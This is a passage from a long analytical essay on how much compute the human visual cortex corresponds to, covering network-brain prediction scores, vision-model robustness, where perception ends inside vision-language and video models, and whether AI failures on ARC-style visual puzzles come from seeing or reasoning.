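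Scores have risen since then. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) compared more than 600 networks with eight sets of recordings. On the largest macaque set, which covers V1, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, an ordinary weighted sum gave a correlation of 0.80 relative to the ceiling and a more flexible method gave 0.85. Squared, these are roughly 64% and 72% of the explainable variance. For fMRI recordings of people looking at everyday scenes, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.72, or about half of the explainable variance. Other human recordings gave much lower scores, down to about 0.25 for one set of electrical recordings from the scalp.

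These figures don't show that networks have become much more like brains since 2014, because a larger sample lets researchers extract more from the same features. The macaque set contains 22,248 pictures, and Gokce and colleagues found that the number of pictures used to fit the weights affected scores more than anything else they varied.

### Better labelling no longer brings better prediction

For several years, networks that labelled pictures more accurately also predicted neurons' responses better. In 2023, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* reported that this relationship had reversed in the inferior temporal cortex. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found the same reversal in two sets of recordings. In one set, predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy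 on ImageNet, the standard labelling test, and explained about half of the neural variance. Predictions then got worse as accuracy rose further. EVA-02, a 2023 network that labels pictures better than people do, predicted neurons' responses no better than a small network from 2019.

Gokce and colleagues found a plateau instead of a decline. Averaged over brain areas and recordings, more accurate networks scored higher, but the gains almost vanished among the best ones. The two groups used different networks and recordings, which may explain the disagreement. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) is closer to the finding of a decline. It measures how closely a network and a brain area agree on the category of individual pictures, and this agreement fell as ImageNet accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.70.

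Gokce and Schrimpf fitted curves to their networks' scores and found that neural prediction levelled off at 0.48 on their tests, however much training compute they assumed. Behavioural similarity, meaning how closely the networks' confusions matched those of primates, kept rising, and its curve approaches a perfect score very slowly. By their formula, a score of 0.9 would take about 10³² FLOP of training, some 500 million times as much as CoAtNet-7 took, which is too large an extrapolation for the curve to be a reliable forecast.

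A plateau in neural prediction is less of a problem for compute estimates than for neuroscience. Carlsmith's standard is task performance, so a network that labels pictures differently from the brain could still show how much compute is enough for labelling. But the plateau does make prediction scores weaker evidence about s.

### Why prediction is not replication

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) describes a concern that a weighted sum may be too flexible to distinguish the brain's actual mechanism from alternatives. Kate Storrs described a related dispute in her conversation with Open Philanthropy. Some researchers think a good model of vision should contain the same features as the neurons, without any reweighting. Others reply that the feature a particular neuron detects is fairly arbitrary. Neurons in two people's brains don't correspond one to one either,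 so it may be enough for a network to contain a suitable set of features to combine.

Some evidence suggests that the resemblance is not just an artifact of fitting. Carlsmith notes that the early layers of image classifiers contain edge detectors like those in V1, and that researchers have used networks to design pictures that make V4 neurons fire more strongly than they naturally do. Designing such pictures is a harder test than predicting responses to ordinary photographs.

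A network's good fit to a brain area still doesn't show which task the area performs. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) trained networks to estimate spatial properties of objects instead of naming them. These networks matched the ventral stream about as well as networks trained on labels. The same recordings would therefore give about equal support to the claim that the ventral stream estimates positions and the claim that it names objects.

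Carlsmith made one attempt to derive the share of vision that an image-recognition network reproduces from neural data. In Cadena's recordings, pictures explained about 28% of the variation in roughly half of the V1 neurons, and networks could predict about half of that. Multiplying the three numbers gives 7% of V1's activity. A network that predicted 70% of the explainable variation would raise the result to 10%. But a network trained on spatial properties could predict a similar percentage of the same neurons' activity, so we can't count that activity as separate shares for labelling and locating objects.

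Storrs considers naming the main object in a scene a tiny part of vision. She guessed that the brain names the object only after building a fuller description of the scene. A network trained only to name objects doesn't need to build such a description. It can rely on any cues that happen to correlate with the names, so she was not surprised that these networks are fragile.

Linsley and colleagues found signs of this in an experiment that asked people to paint over the parts of a picture that best reveal what it shows. In a talk about the project, *Aligning deep networks with human vision will require novel neural architectures*, Serre (2025) explained that people tended to choose the faces of animals and the wheels of vehicles. Other people could classify a briefly shown picture from 1% to 4% of its pixels if those came from the parts chosen most often, but needed at least ten times as many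 if the pixels were random. The pixels that mattered most to the best-matching network captured about half of the variation in people's choices. More accurate networks matched people less closely, and some relied on backgrounds or even watermarks.

### Robustness

Labelling ordinary photographs is largely a solved problem. Linsley and colleagues compared several hundred networks with five people who had labelled most of ImageNet's test pictures over a year, under rules that allowed for more than one object in a picture. About 30% of the networks scored within the human range, and 1% scored above it.

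It is harder to say how much compute a network needs to handle pictures unlike those it learned from. *DINOv3* (2025) is useful here because it describes networks of different sizes and reports the compute for each. The largest learned from 1.7 billion pictures without labels, and the smaller ones learned to imitate it. To test them on labelling, the researchers left each network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output. The table shows the results for pictures 512 pixels square, on ImageNet with corrected labels and on ObjectNet, a collection of deliberately difficult photographs.

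| Network | FLOP per picture | Compute compared with EfficientNet-B2 | ImageNet, corrected labels | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 6.3 × 10¹⁰ | 63 times | 87.0% | 50.9% |
| ViT-B | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 216 times | 89.3% | 64.1% |
| ViT-L | 7.2 × 10¹¹ | 721 times | 90.2% | 74.8% |
| ViT-7B | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 14,515 times | 90.4% | 79.0% |

The largest network uses 230 times as much compute as the smallest and scores only 3 percentage points higher on ImageNet, but 28 points higher on ObjectNet. The value of g therefore depends heavily on which pictures a network has to handle. The last step up in size takes 20 times as much compute and adds 4 points on ObjectNet, which seems a small gain for that much compute. Still, the largest network's accuracy is only about 11 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, whereas Carlsmith cites drops of 40 to 45% for the systems of 2019.

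Extra training can also close such a gap. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested people and networks on pictures partly hidden by geometric patterns. At the strongest setting, even the best networks misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people got right. But one network came close to human performance after the researchers gave it extra training with such patterns. Its architecture stayed the same and it used no more compute per picture than before, so in this case the gap was in what the network had learned. It may still fail on other distortions that people handle easily.

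### Categories and resolution

People recognise far more than the 1,000 categories in the standard test. Carlsmith cites an estimate that people know about 5,000 faces, and a generous estimate that they know 30,000 kinds of object. Storrs had doubts about counting categories, but suggested a rough figure based on common nouns, with perhaps 100 or 1,000 individual examples of each.

Adding categories takes little computation if the network's features already distinguish them. The largest DINOv3 network summarises a picture in 4,096 numbers, and a simple classifier needs one multiplication and one addition per number for each category. A million categories would take about 8 × 10⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of what the network uses to process the picture. Most of the computation goes into producing features good enough to separate a million categories, and this calculation doesn't estimate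 that amount.

SAM 3, a system from Meta, finds and outlines every object in a picture that matches a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", and can follow those objects through a video. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues trained it on pictures labelled with 4 million different phrases and built a test with 207,000 (*SAM 3*, 2025). On a single H200 processor, it takes 30 milliseconds to process a picture with more than 100 detected objects. That is about 33 pictures a second, compared with the ten a second that people can recognise. However, the user has to tell SAM 3 what to look for, while a person can notice a bus without being asked.

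Resolution has also become less of an obstacle. A typical 2020 classifier took in about 150,000 values, far fewer than the optic nerve's million fibres. A 512 × 512 colour image contains about 790,000 values, so the DINOv3 figures in the table already include most of the adjustment for this difference. Compute rises roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. The largest network uses 3.6 × 10¹² FLOP for a 256 × 256 image and about four times as much for a 512 × 512 image.

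It is hard to say how much higher the resolution should be. *DINOv3* used 2,048-pixel pictures to find objects, which would take roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP each if compute kept growing in proportion. But people don't see sharply, or in much colour, away from the centre of their gaze. Storrs thought some of the apparent richness of human vision was an illusion, and a network that processes a whole picture in fine detail may be doing more than the eye.

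### Tasks beyond labelling

In 2020, the 300-fold increase in compute from EfficientNet-B2 to an object detector suggested that each additional visual task might require much more compute. The largest DINOv3 network uses almost 50 times as much compute as that detector, but the same features serve many tasks. The researchers kept the network fixed and added smaller components that located objects, outlined them or estimated their distance. The component for locating objects had 100 million adjustable numbers, compared with nearly 7 billion in the main network, and the combined system outperformed the best earlier ones. The same features were also good enough to match points on an object across different views and to follow objects through a video.

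This helps with Carlsmith's wheelbarrow objection. A network whose features contribute to many tasks, as the visual cortex's neurons probably do, is a more natural comparison for the whole region. It still has to leave out some of the region's work, but we no longer need to isolate the part of the cortex that names things.

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) directly compares networks with people on a task other than labelling images. Each trial showed three pictures, two of the same object from different viewpoints and one of a different object, and the task was to find the odd one out. Some objects were familiar, such as chairs, and others were abstract shapes with no name. More than 300 people took part. The main network, VGGT, had learned to predict distances and camera positions from several views of the same scene, and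 had no training on the task itself.

On a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect performance 100%, VGGT scored 83.0% and people 78.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pictures that were difficult for VGGT also tended to be difficult for people. DINOv2-L, the image network that forms the first stage of VGGT, scored only 28.5% when the researchers used its features alone. VGGT's later stages receive the pictures only through those features, so the features must contain the information about shape in some form, but making it usable takes a good deal of further processing.

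That processing takes relatively little compute. VGGT has about a billion parameters and divides each picture into 37 × 37 = 1,369 patches. If it uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition per patch, it needs 2 × 10⁹ × 1,369, or about 3 × 10¹² FLOP per picture. This rough estimate leaves out some operations, but it is less than a quarter of what the largest DINOv3 network uses.

Several parts of vision remain poorly covered. On a test of recognising actions from their movement, DINOv3 scored 70.1% and a network designed for video scored 73.8%, so networks that process one frame at a time miss some information about movement. The neural-prediction scores come from still pictures. None of these tests measures whether a network can tell which surfaces are slippery or whether a bottle is within reach.

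### What values of g and s are defensible now?

For naming objects, g relative to EfficientNet-B2 now looks more like 100 to 10,000 than Carlsmith's 10 to 1,000. Networks with around 100 times EfficientNet-B2's compute do well on ordinary photographs. The network with almost 15,000 times its compute still gets a fifth of ObjectNet wrong, though better training might achieve the same result with less compute. The newer evidence does not narrow the old range for s of 0.3% to 10%.

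But combining the high end of g with the low end of s would be a mistake. The extra compute produces features that also help with outlining objects and judging distance, so a network that uses it performs more of the visual cortex's functions. It makes more sense to compare a general vision network with a larger share of the visual cortex.

A reasonable choice is ViT-H+, a DINOv3 network that performs nearly as well as the largest in the family with about an eighth of the compute. It uses 1.9 × 10¹² FLOP per picture, or about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. A g of 1 would mean that this much compute is already enough for human-level performance on the tasks the network covers, which is optimistic but possible. A g of 100 allows a factor of about eight for moving to the largest network and a little over ten for that network's remaining errors, though the second factor is a guess,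 as Carlsmith's was.

A range of 10% to 50% for s seems defensible. The lower figure is the highest value Carlsmith considered for labelling alone, and ViT-H+ supports much more than labelling. The upper figure leaves half of the region's capacity for motion, materials, possible actions and activity that has little to do with the current image. Storrs mentioned that 20% to 30% of V1 neurons don't appear to respond to visual input. Both limits are judgements, and no experiment has measured either.

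Without the final division by v, Carlsmith's formula gives a figure for the visual cortex alone:

| Starting point | Model FLOP/s | g | s | Visual cortex FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2, Carlsmith's values | 10¹⁰ | 10 to 1,000 | 0.3% to 10% | 10¹² to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| EfficientNet-B2, updated g | 10¹⁰ | 100 to 10,000 | 0.3% to 10% | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| ViT-H+, general vision | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 to 100 | 10% to 50% | 4 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁶ |

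The range in the last row is 500-fold, compared with more than 3,000-fold in the other two, mainly because a general network can't plausibly represent less than 1% of the visual cortex. The range's low end is 40 times higher than Carlsmith's. The value of s in that row also depends on where vision ends. If what the visual cortex does includes working out that a tiger is running towards the viewer, as the caption studies suggest, then outlines, distances and names are a smaller part of its work, so s should be nearer 10% than 50% and the figure for the visual cortex up to five times higher.

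## Where does perception end inside an AI model?

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued, in *Intelligence without representation*, that AI researchers were skipping the hardest part of intelligence. Programs of the time could work out how a hungry person might use a chair to reach some bananas, but they worked from a researcher's description of the room instead of a photograph. The researcher had already decided that the person, the chair and the bananas mattered, and had written down that people can stand on chairs. Brooks thought that reducing a cluttered world to a few useful symbols was most of the problem, and that it left the program little to do except search through combinations.

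Brooks wanted researchers to build mobile robots that sense and act without a central store of symbols. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, because a creature can cope with fairly complicated surroundings if its senses respond to the right properties. But he thought a creature could get only so far without concepts. *Intelligence without Robots* questioned the need for robots and proposed studying AI agents in operating systems and databases. There, files and commands already have names, so people have done the work that Brooks considered hardest.

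A language model trained only on text is in a similar position, since the people who wrote the text had already put what they saw into words. If Brooks was right, subtracting vision from a whole-brain estimate also removes much of the difficult work. But Brooks was writing about what is hard to program, and a step that took researchers decades to program might need few FLOP to run.

Models that accept pictures have to turn pixels into something they can reason with, so we can look for where this happens and how much compute it takes.

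### From patches to an answer

Most vision-language models have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models built this way. For a picture 512 pixels square, the process goes roughly as follows:

1. The model cuts the picture into patches 16 pixels square, which makes 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches.
2. The vision encoder represents each patch as a list of numbers and revises all the lists in 27 successive layers. In each layer a patch can take in information from every other patch, so the list for a patch of brown fur may come to reflect the dog it belongs to.
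3. The connector merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token, in the same format that the language model uses for words and pieces of words. The picture now consists of 256 tokens.
4. The language model processes these tokens along with the question and produces an answer, one token at a time.

The patch size comes from *ReLoop-UME* (2026), which lists it for the smallest model in the family. *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) uses the same type of encoder and counts 417 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per patch or token. For the version with an 8-billion-parameter language model, this gives:

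encoder: 2 × 4.17 × 10⁸ × 1,024 ≈ 8.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP

language model: 2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 256 ≈ 4.1 × 10¹² FLOP

The connector adds little compute. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested one with 27 million parameters, and a connector of that size would add about 10¹⁰ FLOP. The rule leaves out the computation for comparing patches with one another, which would raise the encoder's estimate by about 15% at this picture size.

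The same calculation for other models in the family, using the sizes in their names, gives these results:

| Model | Encoder, FLOP | Language model on the image tokens, FLOP | Encoder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.1 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 × 10¹² | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.1 × 10¹¹ | 2.0 × 10¹² | 23% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.5 × 10¹¹ | 4.1 × 10¹² | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 5% |
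| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 8.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 7% |

The two smallest models have a 300-million-parameter encoder. The largest has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for each token, so it needs less compute than the 32B model.

The encoder's share in the last column depends heavily on the connector, even though the connector doesn't change how much work the encoder does, so the share is an unreliable measure of how much of the work is visual. If the 8B model's connector did not merge patches, the language model would have to process 1,024 tokens and the encoder's share would fall to 5%. LLaVA-1.5, an older model, does keep every patch, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Flamingo compresses its visual input to 64 tokens, according to *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026). Doing the same in the 8B model would raise the encoder's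 share to about 45%.

The 8B model also uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to write each token of its answer, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP, about three times as much as processing the picture.

### The last layer of the encoder

Bolya and colleagues found that the best visual information in an encoder often comes from a layer before the last. If the encoder did all of the perception and nothing else, the last layer should be the best source. They trained a 50-layer encoder to match pictures and video clips with captions, then connected different layers to a language model with 3 billion parameters. Layer 47 gave an average score of 78.1 on a range of tests, compared with 75.9 for layer 50. On questions about documents and charts, the scores were 65.9 and 56.6. Features for spatial tasks, such as detecting objects, also peaked before the last layer.

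Their explanation is that matching a picture to a caption requires a single summary of the whole picture, which the last few layers produce. These layers belong to the encoder, but much of their computation discards detail that the language model could have used. When Bolya and colleagues removed the last three layers and trained the rest further together with a language model, the best features were in the new last layer. The location of the best features therefore depends on training, and engineers can change it.

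Other designs take features from several depths of the encoder. The connector in *RVLM* (2026) uses the encoder's third-last and ninth-last layers. Qwen3-VL takes features from three levels of its encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, a variant of a technique called DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that in the original version, the later additions came from enlarged sections of the picture. With DeepStack, then, the language model receives visual information after it has started processing. This doesn't seem to be essential, though. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which DeepStack raised some scores and lowered others, and the final model omits it.

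Not everything before the connector is purely visual, either. Many encoders learn from captions, so the words people use for things shape the features from the start. The STEP3-VL team compared a caption-trained encoder that had already been trained further with a language model to one from the DINOv3 family, which learned from pictures alone. DINOv3 was excellent at purely visual tasks but learned slowly when they joined it to a language model. The caption-trained encoder may already contain something like the category "dog", which Block would assign to thought.

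### What the language model does with the picture

*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni et al., 2026) compared the image tokens in each layer of a language model with the same tokens as they entered the model. In models with a visual encoder, the tokens stayed similar to their original form for longer than in models without one, but they eventually changed.

A change in a model's internal numbers could be more visual processing or the start of thinking. The test of three-dimensional shape by Bonnen and colleagues suggests that much visual processing can happen after a good encoder. VGGT did far better on the test than the image network that forms its first stage. It has no language model, so its later stages must be doing visual work.

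The encoder meets Fodor's criterion, encapsulation, in one respect, because it processes the picture without access to the question. If the picture comes before the question, as is common, and each token can draw only on earlier ones, the question can't affect the image tokens in any layer of the language model either. It can affect only how later tokens use them. By Fodor's criterion, seeing would then include everything the language model does to the image tokens. But the language model's parameters also store most of what it knows, including presumably that small children can't swim, and it could use this knowledge when it processes a picture of a pond.

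### Models without a separate encoder

Some newer models have no vision encoder. They feed patches almost directly into the language model and train on pictures and text together. Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling both work this way. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, keeps an encoder but trains it from scratch alongside the language model. We can no longer tell from the parts of such systems where seeing ends, because the same layers process the patches and the words.

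Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, tested what a model loses without an encoder. They trained every part of each model from scratch on the same data sources and compared models with equal total training compute. A language model of 1.7 billion parameters averaged 44.4% on questions about pictures with a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder and 39.0% without it. Adding 0.4 billion parameters to the language model instead did not help.

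They then put the encoder's 0.4 billion parameters inside the language model and reserved them for image tokens. The results depended on the location:

| Where the vision-only parameters were | Average score on questions about pictures |
|---|---|
| Separate encoder | 44.4% |
| First 8 of the language model's 28 layers | 45.0% |
| All 28 layers, thinly spread | 39.4% |
| Last 8 layers | 35.1% |
| None | 39.0% |

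When text tokens could also use the added parameters in the first eight layers, the score was at most 42.3%. Visual processing therefore seems to benefit from having its own capacity in the early layers, but that capacity doesn't have to be in a separate component.

Something similar develops without anyone designing it. In Chen and colleagues' models without an encoder, the early layers transformed image tokens much more than they do in models with one, but processed text in almost the same way. These language models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The models without an encoder concentrated image tokens in fewer experts, as if part of the model had specialised in vision.

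The specialisation takes time to appear. The model was trained only to predict text, so it learned to process pictures only to the extent that its text tokens drew on them. At first the text tokens made little use of the image tokens, which contained little useful information. Then the error dropped sharply over a short period, and in one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model the share of attention going to image tokens rose from 22% to 65%.

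Researchers disagree about whether an encoder is still worth having as models scale up. Brown and colleagues found that models without an encoder needed about three times as much training compute to match models with one, at every size from 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also found a disadvantage at every scale they measured, but it shrank as scale increased, and they predict that it disappears at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP of training compute. Some of Brown and colleagues' runs used well over that amount, up to 2.9 × 10²² FLOP, and the disadvantage remained.

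The two groups measured different things. Chen and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text that accompanies pictures. Models without an encoder had nearly caught up on science and mathematics, where the pictures are mostly symbols and simple diagrams. Chen and colleagues expect these models to catch up much later on captions and on reading text in pictures. They also expect the crossover to come later for small models trained for a very long time, which describes many of Brown and colleagues' runs. Thinking Machines Lab, at least, gave its later model Inkling 2 Small a vision encoder with 292 million parameters.

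The functional boundary in a model without an encoder spans a fairly wide range of compute. Brown and colleagues found that the image tokens kept changing substantially between layers 4 and 13 of 28. Perception would account for 46% of the language model's compute on image tokens if it ended at layer 13, and 29% if it ended at layer 8, where the vision-only parameters stopped in the best arrangement.

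### Visual knowledge from text

Language models also acquire some visual knowledge before they process any pictures. They can write programs that draw scenes, and researchers have used the resulting pictures to train vision models that work on photographs.

To find out where this knowledge comes from, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained language models on different kinds of text, then gave each one the same vision encoder and some training with pictures. The models answered questions about pictures better as the share of reasoning text, such as code, mathematics and science, rose to about 75%. Descriptions of how things look also helped, but a small amount was enough. The best mixture was about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description. The effect was modest, with average scores for all the mixtures in this search between 30.7% and 32.7%.

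Han and colleagues then compared scores across 105 models and concluded that the visual knowledge has two parts, one for perception and one for reasoning. Scores on general questions about pictures correlated with scores on reading text and charts (0.37), and scores on questions that require knowledge correlated with scores on tests of counting, depth and matching (0.33). Correlations between the two pairs were close to zero or slightly negative.

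These correlations are a weak basis for dividing the mind. The grouping is also surprising. Han and colleagues place the tests of counting and depth on the reasoning side, although these tests are known as "vision-centric" and many psychologists would call judging depth a clear example of seeing. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between perception and reasoning is "not always clear".

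A further experiment supports the division better. The researchers attached three encoders to language models trained on varying amounts of reasoning text. More reasoning text improved results on reasoning-heavy tests in much the same way with all three encoders, but results on perception tests depended on the encoder. Removing perception examples from the later training with pictures also hurt performance most on general questions and on reading text and charts.

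This makes a system with vision removed harder to define when estimating compute. A language model without an image encoder can't process a photograph, but its parameters would still include knowledge from text that is useful for seeing. The same may be true of people born blind, who know a great deal about colour and appearance from what others say.

### Solving mazes by making videos

All these models give their final answer in words, but with video generators, both the input and the output can be pictures. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google DeepMind's Veo 3 a picture of a maze as the first frame of a video and instructed it to slide a red circle along the white path to a green one. On 5 × 5 mazes, Veo 3 succeeded in at least one of ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2.

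They call this "chain-of-frames", by analogy with language models that write out their reasoning in steps. The same model could also outline objects, mark edges and complete symmetrical patterns, though it wasn't explicitly trained to do any of these. It scored 0.77 on marking edges, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised system.

A language model rewrites the user's instructions before Veo receives them, and it may have solved some of the puzzles itself. Wiedemer and colleagues think this is likely for Sudoku. For the mazes, they checked that a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve them from the picture on its own. When they gave it the mazes as text instead, Gemini did better than Veo 3 on small mazes but worse on 9 × 9 ones. Once someone has turned a maze into symbols, much of what made it difficult for Gemini is gone, which is close to Brooks's complaint about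 the bananas.

Newer video models soon did better at some aspects of such puzzles. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) scores models separately on fidelity to the maze and on following the rules. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored at least 95 for fidelity on all five types of puzzle. A high score on one measure doesn't guarantee a high score on the other. On one type, Veo 3.1 Pro scored 95.8 for fidelity and Kling v1 only 72.9, but Kling followed the rules slightly better.

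Perception is hard to separate from the rest of Veo's work. Wiedemer and colleagues arrange its abilities in four levels (perceiving, modelling the world, manipulating it and reasoning) but warn that the levels often overlap. The network has to represent the walls to draw them, and it redraws them in every frame as the circle moves. By Beck's criterion, only the first frame involves seeing, because the later ones show things that have not happened. Producing those later frames is more like picturing the sofa in the doorway.

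### Definitions for machines

AI researchers usually define perception by what a model achieves. *From Perception to Cognition* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey, defines it as extracting the relevant information from a picture and matching it with the text of the question. This includes recognising objects and the relations between them. It defines cognition as deciding when and where to look, combining what the model finds, and checking whether the model has enough evidence or needs to look again.

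Zhou and colleagues draw this line in a different place from the philosophers. They make the question being asked part of perception, whereas Fodor would keep it out of seeing. They also count directing attention as cognition. For "child in danger", noticing a small child beside a pond would be perception, and looking again for a fence would be cognition. Most of the models in their survey could not look again, because they processed the picture only once.

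The definition works well for designing tests, including those that try to trace a model's mistakes to seeing or to reasoning. It is less useful for dividing up compute because it doesn't refer to particular layers. The table applies several possible boundaries to Qwen3-VL-8B when it processes one picture and writes a 1,000-token answer, which takes about 2.1 × 10¹³ FLOP in total.

| What counts as perception | FLOP | Share of the total |
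|---|---|---|
| The encoder only | 8.5 × 10¹¹ | 4% |
| The encoder and half of the language model's work on the image tokens | 2.9 × 10¹² | 14% |
| The encoder and all of the language model's work on the image tokens | 5.0 × 10¹² | 24% |

The middle row is only an illustration, loosely based on the 13th of 28 layers in Brown and colleagues' much smaller model. Moving the boundary from the first row to the last multiplies the compute for perception by about six, but the remaining compute falls only from 96% to 76% of the total.

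Even the figure in the last row may be too low, because by Zhou and colleagues' definition perception continues while the model matches the image tokens with the question. Part of the answer could count as perception too. If the user asks for a detailed description of the picture, the model uses most of the 1,000 tokens to describe what is in it, and generating them takes exactly as much compute as generating the same number of tokens of reasoning about whether the child is in danger.

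## When an AI model fails a visual puzzle, did it fail to see or to reason?

Counting layers shows how much compute each part of a model uses, but not which part caused a wrong answer. To find that out, researchers often replace the picture with words. Suppose a vision-language model is shown a photograph of a child beside a pond and answers that nobody is in danger. A researcher could then tell it that a small child is standing one step from the water with no adult nearby. If the model now recognises the danger, it can reason about the scene but had failed to see it properly. If it still misses the danger, its reasoning is probably at fault, unless the description left out something important.

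### Describing one picture at a time

Much of this work uses puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the position of a yellow square in the corner determines how far a green shape rotates.

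People find these puzzles easy as pictures but much harder when the grids are written as rows of numbers. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) suspected that AI models have similar trouble with the pictures, and that their low scores understated how well they reason.

The test had two stages. First, a model described each picture in words without seeing the others. Then a model received all the descriptions, along with the original pictures, and tried to solve the puzzle. The first stage has to describe each picture separately because the rule only shows up when the pictures are compared. A model that saw a whole pair might write that the green shape had turned by 90 degrees, which would reveal the rule.

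Wang, Huang and colleagues used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids and fewer colours. Bongard-LOGO shows some drawings that share a concept and others that lack it, and the solver has to sort new drawings into these two groups. ACRE shows six scenes with objects and a board that may light up, and the solver has to predict whether new combinations of objects will light it up.

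| Puzzles | Model | Solved from pictures alone | Solved with the model's own descriptions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

The effect was much larger when a stronger model wrote the descriptions. With descriptions from GPT-4o, LLaVA-1.5 solved 82.5% of the ACRE puzzles, while GPT-4o solved 93% on its own. GPT-4o's descriptions closed about 85% of the gap between the two models.

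The researchers also read the models' written reasoning on samples of 50 or 100 puzzles and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. Across the three sets, perception accounted for 103 of the 120 failures from pictures alone, or 86%. But this method can overstate the role of perception, because perception comes first. If a model misread a grid and would also have missed the rule, only the misreading counts. On Mini-ARC, adding descriptions reduced perception errors from 39 to 24 but raised reasoning errors from 5 to 13, so the model solved only seven more puzzles out of 50. Evidently, some of the puzzles it had misread were also too hard for it to reason through.

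The gains in the table also have more than one explanation. The model wrote the descriptions itself, so it could already extract the information when it had to describe one picture at a time. Zhou and colleagues count deciding where and when to look as cognition, and by that definition some of the improvement was in cognition rather than perception. Writing the descriptions also let the model do more computation before it answered.

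### Current models and the skills they still lack

GPT-4o's 8% is a poor guide to what models can do now. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC tests, had verified a best commercial-model score of 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original test. By November 2026, it listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the original and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The model also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, where the solver must discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by playing them.

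The slightly older GPT-6 Astra had already nearly solved the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the test also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. With that reasoning preserved, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Its notes described the games in a kind of code, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Astra was writing its own descriptions, much as Wang, Huang and colleagues had made GPT-4o do.

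These scores don't show that the models see well. ARC's grids are visually simple, and researchers often give them to models as text. On tests of more ordinary visual skills, the best models match people at some things and are well behind at others. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested GPT-6 Astra and five other leading models on 34 abilities. Some of Astra's scores were:

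| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning about pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Reading text | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Visual logic puzzles | 81.1 | 87.0 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Locating a described object in three dimensions | 73.8 | 95.0 |

Models also have trouble with precise geometry. When six models reconstructed a 3D scene from several views, the best made about 2.3 times as much error as a specialised system.

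*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. Three people had to answer each question correctly and independently before it was included. GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models tested, but even with three attempts at each question it got only 65.6% right overall and 27.5% on counting. These figures exaggerate how often models fail, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models could already answer reliably. Astra scored 82.7 for counting in the other test, which shows how much the choice of questions matters.

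AI models also show weaknesses on other recent vision tests. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.4% for counting and 55.5% for judging depth on the PerceptionBench test, although the GPT-5.6 family reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score, 65.2 out of 100, in *MarrBench* (2026), which gives AI agents classic vision tasks such as tracing the outlines of glands in a microscope image.

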